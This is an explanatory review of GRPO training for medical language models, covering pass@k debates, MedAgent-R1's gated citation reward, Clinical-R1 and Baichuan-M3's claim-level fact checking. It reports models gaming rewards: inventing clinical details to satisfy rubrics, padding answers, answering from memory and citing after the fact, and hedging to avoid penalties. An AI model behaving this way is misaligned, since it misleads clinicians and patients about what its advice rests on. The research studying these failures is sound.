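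In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on models that read images as well as text. They removed questions that a small model got right either zero times or at least seven times in 16 attempts, which should reduce the number of unanimous groups. This left 16,512 text questions from medical exams and 115,456 image questions that GPT-3.5 had written from journal figures. The reward was +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, which makes no difference once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. The scores below are averages over six tests with medical images.

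| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 32.8 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning on images | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| GRPO on text | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| GRPO on images | 52.3 | 53.7 |

The score of a version with 32 billion parameters rose from 60.2 to 63.1 after GRPO on text questions, close to GPT-4o's 63.7. Training on text questions worked better than training on image questions, even though the tests involve images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the questions, since the text questions came from exams written by people and GPT-3.5 wrote the image questions.

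The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. Fine-tuning the smaller model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning lowered its score by 16 points, which suggests that something went wrong with the fine-tuning. The paper also gives two different learning rates for it, one ten times the other. The gain from GRPO at 7 billion parameters is small overall, and the score on a radiology test fell by four points.

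An outside retest in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) reversed that result, with the 7-billion-parameter model scoring 53.6 on the same six benchmarks and its untrained starting model scoring 56.5. Scores on five of the tests move in half-point steps, which suggests only about 200 questions per test, so the retest doesn't firmly show that training did harm. But it makes a gain of 1.4 points hard to rely on.

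### New reasoning or better sampling

A model that gives the correct answer, "acetazolamide", in half of its attempts may give it in nine out of ten after training. Its exam score rises, although it could already produce the answer. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than this. They test this with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k responses is right. If training only raises the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays the same.

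Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up, and sometimes overtook them, as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

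Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. The untrained model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning. They also found that the trained models' reasoning was already fairly likely under the untrained models. *DeepSeekMath* had similarly reported in 2024 that GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote among responses but not pass@k.

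The medical evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Jeddi and colleagues tested three related models with 7 billion parameters on sets of small medical images. On images of blood cells, the general starting model picked the right label 13% of the time, a version with medical fine-tuning 76%, and a version with medical reinforcement learning 14%. Fine-tuning also raised pass@k across the tasks, while the reinforcement-learning model often had a lower pass@k than the starting model. Different teams had built these models with different data, so Jeddi and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves. It raised accuracy on the kind of image used in training, up to a limit set by the starting model's pass@16, but improved it little on other kinds. GRPO worked best on models that had already been fine-tuned, and raised one such model's average on the six image benchmarks from 62.2 to 64.9.

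However, pass@k is harder to interpret on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. A lower pass@16 may therefore mean only that the trained model varies its answers less. Jeddi and colleagues checked the model's chosen option but not whether its reasoning was sound, so their results are weaker evidence of lost ability than the mathematics results.

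AlphaMed's developers say instead that reasoning emerged from reinforcement learning alone, because the model began to work in numbered steps without having seen examples. But they had already asked the untrained model to reason step by step when they rated the difficulty of their questions. Liu and colleagues likewise found that nearly all the untrained models they examined sometimes stopped to correct themselves. Their pilot results are also easier to explain by better sampling than by new ability. Huang and colleagues call their gain an increase in "sampling efficiency".

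*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence for new ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They first looked for problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts or not at all in 256. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then trained it with GRPO on a wider set. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

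This result agrees with Yue and colleagues more than the two titles suggest. Both papers find that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little at large k, and Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model can extend what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues show that very few examples may be enough for this, and they cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning also extended a model's abilities. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the limit they found may not apply to those models.

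Better sampling is still useful in a clinic, where a doctor usually asks once and reads one answer. It would help less with missing knowledge, and *G3PO* attributes larger models' higher medical scores partly to better recall of facts. Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions could still teach a model some facts. A model that doesn't know which drug prevents mountain sickness will sometimes guess acetazolamide, and rewarding that guess can make the model more likely to give that answer again.

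## What happens to explanations when only the final answer is rewarded

Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false explanations along with right answers, but exam scores can't show whether this makes a medical model's explanations worse in practice. Two groups have tested this directly, each by training two versions of a medical model from the same starting point, one rewarded only for its answers and the other also for its explanations.

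*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found that rewarding only the final answer nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found more false claims after answer-only training, but the harm looks smaller on its measures.

### One search model, trained three ways

MedAgent-R1 is a search agent, a language model that can look things up before it answers. It writes down what it needs to know, then searches clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of medical facts, or summaries of research papers, and gets back numbered results. After one or more searches, it writes an evidence section, in which every sentence should cite at least one result by number, and then answers. *FaithMed* (2026), which introduces another medical search agent, describes rewarding only the final answer as the standard way to train such models with GRPO.

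Chen, Zhang and Cai fine-tuned a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 38,000 worked examples. GPT-4o planned the examples and a larger Qwen model carried out the searches. The team kept an example only if its answer was right and the search results supported its claims reasonably well on average. They then used GRPO to train two versions of the fine-tuned model, with eight responses to each question. One version was rewarded for its answer alone, while the other got credit for a right answer only if its citations supported every claim in the evidence section.

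| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer-only GRPO | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the support requirement | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Accuracy is an average over four exams: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. The other two columns are based on 800 of the exam questions. A claim counts as unsupported if it cites nothing, or if GPT-5.5 judges that none of the results it cites supports it. Three physicians wrote lists of what a good evidence section should contain, and evidence completeness measures how well the model's claims match those lists, on a scale of 0 to 100.

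The answer-only reward raised accuracy by 5 points but made the explanations worse on both measures. The support requirement reversed this decline without lowering accuracy. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the support requirement than with the answer-only reward, but this difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is probably noise.

A combined quality score would have hidden the problem. GPT-5.5 also rated the responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities. After answer-only training, the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65, even though support for the claims fell from 3.25 to 2.82. Medical correctness, relevance and consistency improved.

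Chen, Zhang and Cai think the model learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterward. In one of their examples, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes has had a heart attack. Both GRPO versions correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also protects the heart. The answer-only version searched once, found a guideline, and made three claims, only one of which the guideline supported. The second, uncited, was that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The third claim, also uncited, gave the minimum kidney function for taking the drug and roughly agrees with its label. The other version searched three times, found the trial report and the label, and described the 38% correctly.

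Both uncited claims count as unsupported, although only one of them is false. The 31.8% therefore measures a loss of grounding, and the share of false claims could be much lower. Chen, Zhang and Cai also don't separate claims without a citation from claims with a misleading one. The share of claims with a citation ranged from 72% to 98% across the models they tested, so missing citations could account for much of the increase. Missing citations would be less dangerous than misleading ones, because a doctor can see that a citation is missing but has to open a cited source to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

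### A reward with a gate

Chen, Zhang and Cai call the support requirement a gate. The full reward is

reward = right answer × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × search use

The first term is 1 if the answer is right and the gate is open, and 0 otherwise. A small verifier estimates how likely it is that a cited result implies each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is open (1) and "support" is the average of the scores. Otherwise, the gate is closed (0) and "support" is −0.5. "Search relevance" is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and "search use" is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

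A response that makes three relevant searches and whose claims have an average score of 0.9 earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 1.61 if its answer is right and every claim is supported. If one claim lacks support, a right answer earns 0 − 0.25 + 0.2 − 0.04 = −0.09. A wrong answer with full support earns 0.61, which is more than a right answer with one unsupported claim. This ranking seems strange for a medical model, but a response earns the most when it is both right and supported, and accuracy didn't fall.

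The gate changes the advantages in the mountain sickness example. Suppose all eight responses cite an article explaining that acetazolamide inhibits carbonic anhydrase, and the reward consists only of its first term.

| Responses | Answer | Explanation | Advantage, answer-only | Reward with gate | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Acetazolamide | Inhibits carbonic anhydrase (supported) | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
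| 2 | Acetazolamide | Blocks beta receptors (unsupported) | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Digoxin or diltiazem | Various | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is now 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two supported right answers get 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and the other six get −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training discourages the beta-receptor explanation as strongly as a wrong answer. It also discourages the word "acetazolamide" in the two responses that give that explanation, but the two supported responses reinforce the word more strongly.

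The gate also lets the model learn through GRPO from questions it always answers correctly, which provide no training signal when only the answer is rewarded. If all eight responses gave the answer "acetazolamide" but four included the false explanation, the four with supported explanations would get +1 and the others −1.

However, the gate only checks whether a cited source supports a claim, so it passes false claims that repeat an error in the source. It also rejects true claims that the model learned in training but hasn't found a source for.

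To see which parts of the reward mattered, Chen, Zhang and Cai retrained the model without each of them.

| Reward | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Without the gate and the support term | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Without search relevance | 73.4% | 6.5% |
| Without the penalty for searches | 74.9% | 5.8% |

The support term accounts for most of the reduction in unsupported claims, lowering them from 28.5% to 12.8%, and the gate lowers them further to 4.7%. Without the gate, a right answer still receives its full point when a claim is unsupported, so the unsupported claim lowers the total reward but rarely by enough to outweigh the right answer. The penalty for searches made little difference. It was meant to stop the model from collecting many results and citing several for each claim in case one supported it.

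When Chen, Zhang and Cai doubled the weight on support from 0.5 to 1, evidence completeness rose from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about a point and the model began to hedge.

How the model was fine-tuned before GRPO also affected the result. The team trained it to write its own searches and reasoning, but not to reproduce the search results in the examples. When it was trained to reproduce those too, 9.2% of the final model's claims were unsupported. Chen, Zhang and Cai think the model had partly memorized the evidence instead of learning to look it up.

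### How far the measurements hold up

GPT-5.5 judged whether each claim was supported, so the percentages of unsupported claims depend on its accuracy. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims, half from each GRPO version, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3%. Most disagreements were about claims that required a small medical inference. For example, a drug label may advise against a drug when kidney function is below 30, and the model may conclude that a patient whose kidney function is 72 needs no change in dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so GPT-5.5 is somewhat too strict.

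The physicians found 29.9% of the answer-only version's claims unsupported and 5.2% of the gated version's, close to GPT-5.5's overall figures. This match gives only limited support to those figures, because the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, which should have raised both percentages, and left out uncited claims, which should have lowered them. The large gap between the two versions is more believable than either percentage. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found nearly the same gap, 32.5% against 5.2%.

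Separately, three physicians rated responses to 200 questions without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale for the use of evidence, the gated version averaged 4.32 and the answer-only version 2.87. This is the best evidence that doctors, and not only other language models, can see the difference.

The result also held for a larger model, with 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning alone left 15.2% of claims unsupported, answer-only GRPO raised this to 30.5%, and the gated reward lowered it to 4.3%. Accuracy was 73.5%, 77.8% and 78.4%, respectively. Doubling the model's size hardly changed the effect, but the strongest models of late 2026 are far larger, and Chen, Zhang and Cai did not test an answer-only reward on any of that size.

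Their safety result is weaker. They gave the models 1,000 conversations from HealthBench and had GPT-5.5 score the replies from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.3 | 50.5 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 65.8 | 51.3 |
| Gated GRPO | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 75.5 | 61.5 |

Answer-only training improved accuracy by 9.5 points and left safety almost unchanged, while the gated version scored 13.2 points higher on safety than the answer-only version. But Chen, Zhang and Cai replaced HealthBench's physician-written criteria with their own rubric, which covers correctness, relevance, support, consistency and overclaiming. The rubric has no safety criterion, and the paper doesn't explain how GPT-5.5 scored safety. Two of the five criteria are close to what the gate rewards, so the safety gain may partly reflect better citations instead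 of safer advice. The three physicians also rated the safety of recommendations, but the paper reports only their ratings of the evidence.

The same team built the model, the 800-question test and the rubric. The three physicians who rated the responses had also written the reference lists. The main finding is still credible because the gap is very large and appears on several measures, but someone outside the team should repeat the comparison with an independent test.

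### Clinical-R1 and the case without search

Clinical-R1 has no search tool, so its explanations come from the question and the model's memory. Gu and colleagues started from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and trained it on MedQA questions, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a variant called CRPO (Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization). CRPO calculates advantages in the same way but uses a different reward:

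reward = 10 × right answer + structure + 0.5 × consistency

"Structure" is worth 1 if the response contains a reasoning section, with an intuitive and an analytical part, followed by a conclusion, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the reasoning. "Consistency" is the share of the text that is usable, which discourages the model from switching to other languages or adding irrelevant text. The maximum is 12 points.

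None of these points depends on whether the explanation is true. A response that wrongly says acetazolamide blocks beta receptors, and repeats this in its conclusion, could still earn all 12 points. Gu and colleagues in effect tested whether a model writes truer explanations when it has to organize them better.

Two language models, GPT-5 and the small Llama-3.1-8B, counted claims in the responses. The "faithfulness" score is the number of distinct, relevant claims that are medically accurate and fit the case, so it is closer to a measure of factual correctness than of reasoning faithfulness. The "hallucination" score is the number of fabricated or unsupported claims.

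| Exam | Claims per response | Before training | GRPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Accurate ("faithfulness") | 6.38 | 6.85 | 9.28 |
| MedQA | Hallucinated | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| MedMCQA | Accurate ("faithfulness") | 4.66 | 4.71 | 7.13 |
| MedMCQA | Hallucinated | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | Accurate ("faithfulness") | 6.25 | 6.88 | 9.27 |
| MedXpertQA | Hallucinated | 0.69 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

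GRPO raised accuracy on MedQA from 42.0% to 50.4%, and CRPO raised it to 52.4%. GRPO also increased the number of hallucinated claims on all three exams, by 75% on MedQA, while the number of accurate claims barely changed. The share of counted claims that were hallucinated, a rough error rate, was 10% on MedQA before training, 15% after GRPO and 10% after CRPO. The pattern was nearly the same on the other two exams.

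CRPO therefore seems to have prevented the rise in the error rate. But the trained model's responses still contained more hallucinated claims than the untrained model's, because they contained more claims overall. Gu and colleagues attribute the low error rate to the requirement that the conclusion refer back to the reasoning, which they say penalizes unsupported additions. The reward includes no such penalty, so it is unclear why the error rate stayed low. CRPO may have encouraged the model to discuss more details of the case, most of which it could copy correctly from the question.

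Gu and colleagues built their final model, Clinical-R1-3B, by fine-tuning a model to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then training it with CRPO. After the fine-tuning, the choice of reward mattered less. On MedQA, responses averaged 0.81 hallucinated claims with GRPO and 0.76 with CRPO. On MedXpertQA, the averages were 0.80 and 0.79, and the GRPO version made more accurate claims. The paper doesn't list scores for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether GRPO made its explanations worse.

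One of their examples shows a different kind of failure, in which the response contains the right explanation but ends in the wrong answer. A 77-year-old woman probably has lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and the task is to choose the risk factor responsible. She previously had breast cancer treated with radiation. In the version with fine-tuning and GRPO, the reasoning describes the radiation as "a big risk factor", but the final answer is the breast cancer. The CRPO version correctly chooses the radiation, with an explanation that the treatment, not the earlier cancer, caused the risk. A single example can't show how often this happens.

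GRPO looks less harmful in *Clinical-R1* than in *MedAgent-R1* mainly because the two papers count different things. *Clinical-R1* credits a model without a search tool for recalling a true fact, whereas *MedAgent-R1* counts the same fact as unsupported unless the model cites a search result that contains it. The *MedAgent-R1* figure for unsupported facts therefore rises when a model relies more on memory and less on reading, even if it remembers correctly. The models also started from different points, since Chen, Zhang and Cai had selected their fine-tuning examples for good grounding, which answer-only training could then undo.

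In their summary chart, Gu and colleagues show hallucination as 100 minus the number of claims, so that higher is better. On MedQA, the 75% increase would therefore appear as a small drop, from 99.3 to 98.8. They didn't have people check the counts, and they acknowledge that human evaluation is needed.

### Similar experiments outside medicine

A third comparison used short passages of general text instead of medical sources. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a passage and used a judge model to check whether the passage supported each answer. After GRPO that rewarded only the final answer, the share of supported answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 90.1% to 81.8%, while its accuracy score hardly changed.

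In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers that the passage supported rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, but on a set of news articles the model's chain of thought became less grounded as training went on. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that GRPO had improved grounding.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether an unsupported step does any harm when the final answer is right. They took such responses from the two models before training and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported steps. The smaller model gave an unsupported answer to 59% of the new questions and the larger one to 49%. These percentages exaggerate the danger, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five written for each response. Still, the result suggests that many of the steps reflected real misreadings of the passage. A medical model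 that wrongly treats acetazolamide as a beta blocker could similarly recommend it correctly for mountain sickness but give bad advice about combining it with a heart drug.

Search agents for general questions have the same weakness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used a judge model to check whether the reasoning of several agents trained with answer-only rewards was grounded in the results of each search. On questions that require combining several facts, Search-R1, a widely used agent, scored 0.56 out of 1, and the best agent scored 0.59. Without scores for the same models before this training, these results don't show that the reward caused the problem.

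### Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a gated reward can't guarantee that a citation shows where an answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced the statement. A model that knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that supports the answer. The resulting citation is correct but unfaithful, and looks the same as a faithful one.

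Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with general questions. They gave a model five passages and had it cite one after each sentence. Then they copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the original article was still among the passages.

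The untrained model, from the same Qwen family and of the same size as MedAgent-R1, moved its citation in 14.0% of cases on questions about Wikipedia articles and in 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. Three search agents built from that model with answer-based rewards did so about as often. Only R-Search clearly differed, reaching 5.9% on the web pages. The study could reliably have detected a change of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement or deterioration.

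This seems to conflict with *MedAgent-R1*, where answer-only training added 15 points to the share of unsupported claims, but the two studies measured different failures. A citation can move to the wrong passage even when the original citation was well supported. Khan and Bhuyan also gave their agents fixed passages, so the agents had no search to skip, as MedAgent-R1 could. They point out that a passage that now contains the words of the answer is arguably legitimate to cite.

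Chen, Zhang and Cai replaced all of the model's search results with results for another, randomly chosen question, and in a further test removed the results altogether. If the model relies on what it finds, its accuracy should fall.

| Training | Normal results | Results for another question | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Answer-only GRPO | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
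| Gated GRPO | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With the wrong results, the gated version lost 17 points and the answer-only version lost 5. The sizes of these drops are uncertain. Chen, Zhang and Cai say they used the 800-question test throughout, but the normal scores are identical to the averages over the full exams, and a score of 74.56% isn't possible on 800 questions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions when given the wrong results, because both answered the same questions. The answer-only version scored 11 points higher.

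This is good evidence that the answer-only version took most of its answers from memory and that the gated version relied more on its searches. It doesn't show that any particular citation influenced an answer, since the researchers swapped all the results at once. The gated model could choose an answer after reading one result and then cite another that also supports it. Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that their reward can enforce grounding but can't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

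Relying on searches can also lower accuracy when they return nothing. In that case, the gated version's accuracy was 13 points lower than the answer-only version's, although both had started from the same model and probably had much the same medical knowledge. The gated version was never rewarded in training for a right answer without a source.

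## Rewards that check each factual claim

The gated reward that Chen, Zhang and Cai used for MedAgent-R1 checks claims only against the search results the model cites. A model that answers from memory cites nothing, so its verifier has to find the evidence itself. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model trained with such a verifier. The model, released by the Chinese AI company Baichuan, has 235 billion parameters, far more than the models in most experiments on this question. In the company's own test, adding the fact check to training roughly halved the share of false claims and lowered the model's HealthBench score by about one point.

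### How rubric rewards encouraged invented details

Baichuan added the fact check because its previous reward had side effects. For Baichuan-M2, a model with 32 billion parameters, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Baichuan-M2*, used a modified GRPO and replaced the answer key with rubrics in much of the training. A generator model wrote criteria for each question, covering such things as diagnosis, treatment, communication and safety. A judge model then decided which criteria the response met. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and Baichuan-M3 turns the judge's decisions into a score between 0 and 1:

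rubric score = (weights of the criteria met − sum of the negative weights) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

Suppose a rubric for the mountain sickness question gives 10 points for recommending acetazolamide, 5 for asking about other medicines, and −5 for advising someone with symptoms to keep climbing. A response that only recommends acetazolamide scores (10 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.75. As on HealthBench, adding the false claim about beta receptors would not lower the score.

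When the team prompted the judge to check whether a response showed an undesirable behavior, it often rated whether the response was good instead, so the team wrote separate prompts for positive and negative criteria.

Rubrics also reward coverage, and M2's responses began to "cover everything". To counter this, the team gave shorter responses a larger bonus (4 ÷ √length, in tokens), but only if they already scored well in a group with high scores. A 400-token response earned an extra 0.2 and a 1,600-token response an extra 0.1. According to the 2025 paper, M2 may still hallucinate.

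*Baichuan-M3* describes a more serious problem with M2. Once M2 met the common criteria, it could gain more points only by adding rarer clinical details, and it invented some of them. It also padded its responses and fell back on defensive templates. Dou and colleagues blame the rubrics, which depended only on the question and so were easy to exploit. They don't report how often M2 invented details to satisfy a criterion. But a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults, except to make the successor look better, and an experiment with M3 also supports their account.

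For M3, the team therefore also wrote criteria based on the model's responses. An agent searches high-scoring responses for hidden faults and drafts criteria against those faults, and human experts review the drafts. A new criterion takes effect only if many responses violate it, and the team retires it once violations have almost disappeared. This method works for recurring faults but can't anticipate every false statement a model might make, so M3's training also checks individual claims.

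### From one response to a list of verdicts

Suppose that during training M3 answers the mountain sickness question with ten claims. Three are false, including the claim that acetazolamide blocks beta receptors.

An extraction model with 8 billion parameters first splits the response into atomic claims. It replaces pronouns, so "it blocks beta receptors" becomes "acetazolamide blocks beta receptors", and drops duplicates and fragments that can't be checked. It also leaves out any wrong exam options that the response repeats, since they would otherwise count as errors in the response.

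GPT-5 extracts claims better but is too slow for training, so the team trained the smaller extractor to imitate it. The extractor then found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30.5% before that training. The other 27.2% are not checked, so the policy isn't penalized if they are false. Of the extractor's claims, 45.6% had no match in GPT-5's list. GPT-5 may have missed these claims, or the extractor may have made them up.

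Next, a search agent looks for evidence in clinical guidelines and other medical sources. It determines when it has enough evidence, then labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. It should label the claim about beta receptors refuted.

A single round of training can produce thousands of claims, and searching for all of them would take too long. But responses to the same question share many claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them. It first looks for a stored claim with identical wording. If there is none, it compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to find one with nearly the same meaning. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from under 40% early in training to about 80% later, and reusing verdicts cut the number of searches by about 85%.

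Reusing verdicts also introduces errors, because claims that differ only in a dose can look equivalent. If the system has stored "supported" for 125 mg of acetazolamide twice a day, a response that recommends 1,250 mg might receive the same verdict. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this and say a later weighting step deals with it. But that step also compares claims by similarity and never rechecks a verdict, so it is hard to see how it could catch a wrong dose.

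### Dilution and excessive caution

The simplest way to use the verdicts is to subtract the share of false claims from the rubric score:

reward = rubric score − α × (false claims ÷ all claims)

Here α sets the size of the penalty. The example response has 3 false claims in 10, a share of 0.3. If the policy adds 20 trivial true claims, such as that mountain air is thinner than air at sea level, the share falls to 3 in 30, or 0.1. This dilution cuts the penalty by two thirds, although all three errors remain.

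The policy can also avoid the penalty by saying less. "Acetazolamide may help, but ask your doctor" contains hardly anything that could be false. It would lose rubric points for missing advice, but if α is large, the reduction in the penalty outweighs that loss. Such excessive caution doesn't help a patient who needs a dose.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran into both problems outside medicine. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they used GRPO to train a model on general questions that need long answers. When they rewarded only the share of true claims, the model wrote shorter and less detailed responses. When they also rewarded detail, it added correct facts that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model correctly replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available,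 and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their final reward has three parts:

reward = true claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + a × log(1 + true claims) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0)

Because of the logarithm, each additional true claim adds less to the reward than the one before, and the judge discourages irrelevant padding. The added 1 in the first term discourages very short answers, since a single true claim scores 0.5 on that term while 50 true claims score 0.98. Across six benchmarks, the rate of false or unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average. The responses contained 23% more true claims and were no less helpful overall.

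### How Baichuan-M3 counters dilution

M3's training first groups claims that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. It then gives each remaining claim a weight, which is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the response, and calculates

factual penalty = weights of flagged claims ÷ weights of all claims

A claim is flagged if its verdict is refuted or uncertain. If the ten claims in the example have equal weight, the penalty is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Adding 20 restatements of one new true claim lowers it only to 3 ÷ 11 = 0.27, because the restatements merge into a single claim.

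Twenty different trivial true claims don't merge, so their effect on the penalty depends on their weights. If each weighs a quarter as much as the other claims, the penalty falls to 3 ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.2. If all the claims weigh the same, it falls to 3 ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.1, as it would without weighting.

Dou and colleagues intend the weights to reflect a claim's importance to the response, but the formula may not achieve this. A trivial truth in its own sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly and so gets a weight close to 1, while a central claim that shares a long sentence with three others could weigh less. Merging therefore probably does more than weighting to prevent dilution, though the team didn't test them separately.

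The penalty is also the same for uncertain claims as for refuted ones. If a response makes a true statement about a rare disease and the search agent finds little evidence either way, the policy receives the same penalty as for a false statement. This could make M3 less likely to state correct but poorly documented facts.

### How Baichuan-M3 counters excessive caution

To keep the policy from falling silent, M3's reward applies the penalty in full only to responses with a high rubric score:

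reward = rubric score − λ × factual penalty

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (rubric score − 0.85) ÷ 0.2))

The weight λ is close to 0 for low rubric scores and close to 1 for high ones. The last two columns show the reward for responses with 10% and 30% of their weighted claims flagged.

| Rubric score | Penalty weight λ | Reward, 10% flagged | Reward, 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.749 | 0.748 |
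| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.851 | 0.652 |

The model can thus learn to give useful advice before false claims reduce its reward much. But a response with a rubric score of 0.75 would lose less than 0.01 even if every claim in it were false, and the three errors in the mountain sickness example lowered the reward by only 0.002. Low scores are most likely on questions that are hard for the model, where it probably also makes up the most claims. Patients will ask such questions too, but the reward does almost nothing to discourage errors on them. How much this matters depends on how many responses score below 0.75. Dou and colleagues chose the thresholds by studying the distribution of rubric scores but don't report that distribution.

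The table also shows that a response with 30% of its claims flagged earns less at a rubric score of 0.95 than at 0.75, so the policy would lose reward by improving its advice without correcting its facts. The reward falls between these two scores only if more than about 20% of the claims are flagged, which is well above M3's average, so this may seldom matter.

Ordinary GRPO could weaken the protection for low-scoring responses. If eight responses all have a rubric score of 0.75, their rewards differ only by tiny factual penalties, but dividing by the standard deviation would turn those differences into full-sized advantages. This would discourage false claims, but it would also bring back the pressure to say less. M2's version of GRPO avoids this by omitting the division.

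### What the fact check gained

The team measured false claims with its own test, HealthBench-Hallu, which applies the claim check to responses to HealthBench conversations. The last column below shows the test's overall hallucination rate, which counts each uncertain claim as half a refuted claim.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
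| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact check in training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The clearest evidence comes from comparing M3 with and without the fact check. With it, the share of refuted claims fell by 48% and the share of uncertain claims by 43%, while the HealthBench score dropped by 1.1 points. If HealthBench responses contain a few dozen claims each, as the responses used to test the extractor did, M3 still makes roughly one refuted claim per response with the fact check, compared with about two without it.

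Dou and colleagues report that M3 has the lowest hallucination rate of the models they compared. It beat GPT-5.2 only because it made fewer uncertain claims, and GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer refuted ones. M3's training penalized uncertain claims directly, while GPT-5.2 was presumably not trained against this verifier.

HealthBench-Hallu closely resembles the training reward, which could inflate M3's score. The test uses GPT-5 to extract claims and runs fresh searches instead of reusing verdicts, so M3 can't have gained merely by exploiting the weaker extractor or errors in stored verdicts. But if the search agent tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, it will probably do so in the test too. The team reports how well the extractor works but not how often physicians agree with the agent's verdicts. The test also gives a dangerous dosing error the same weight as a harmless mistake.

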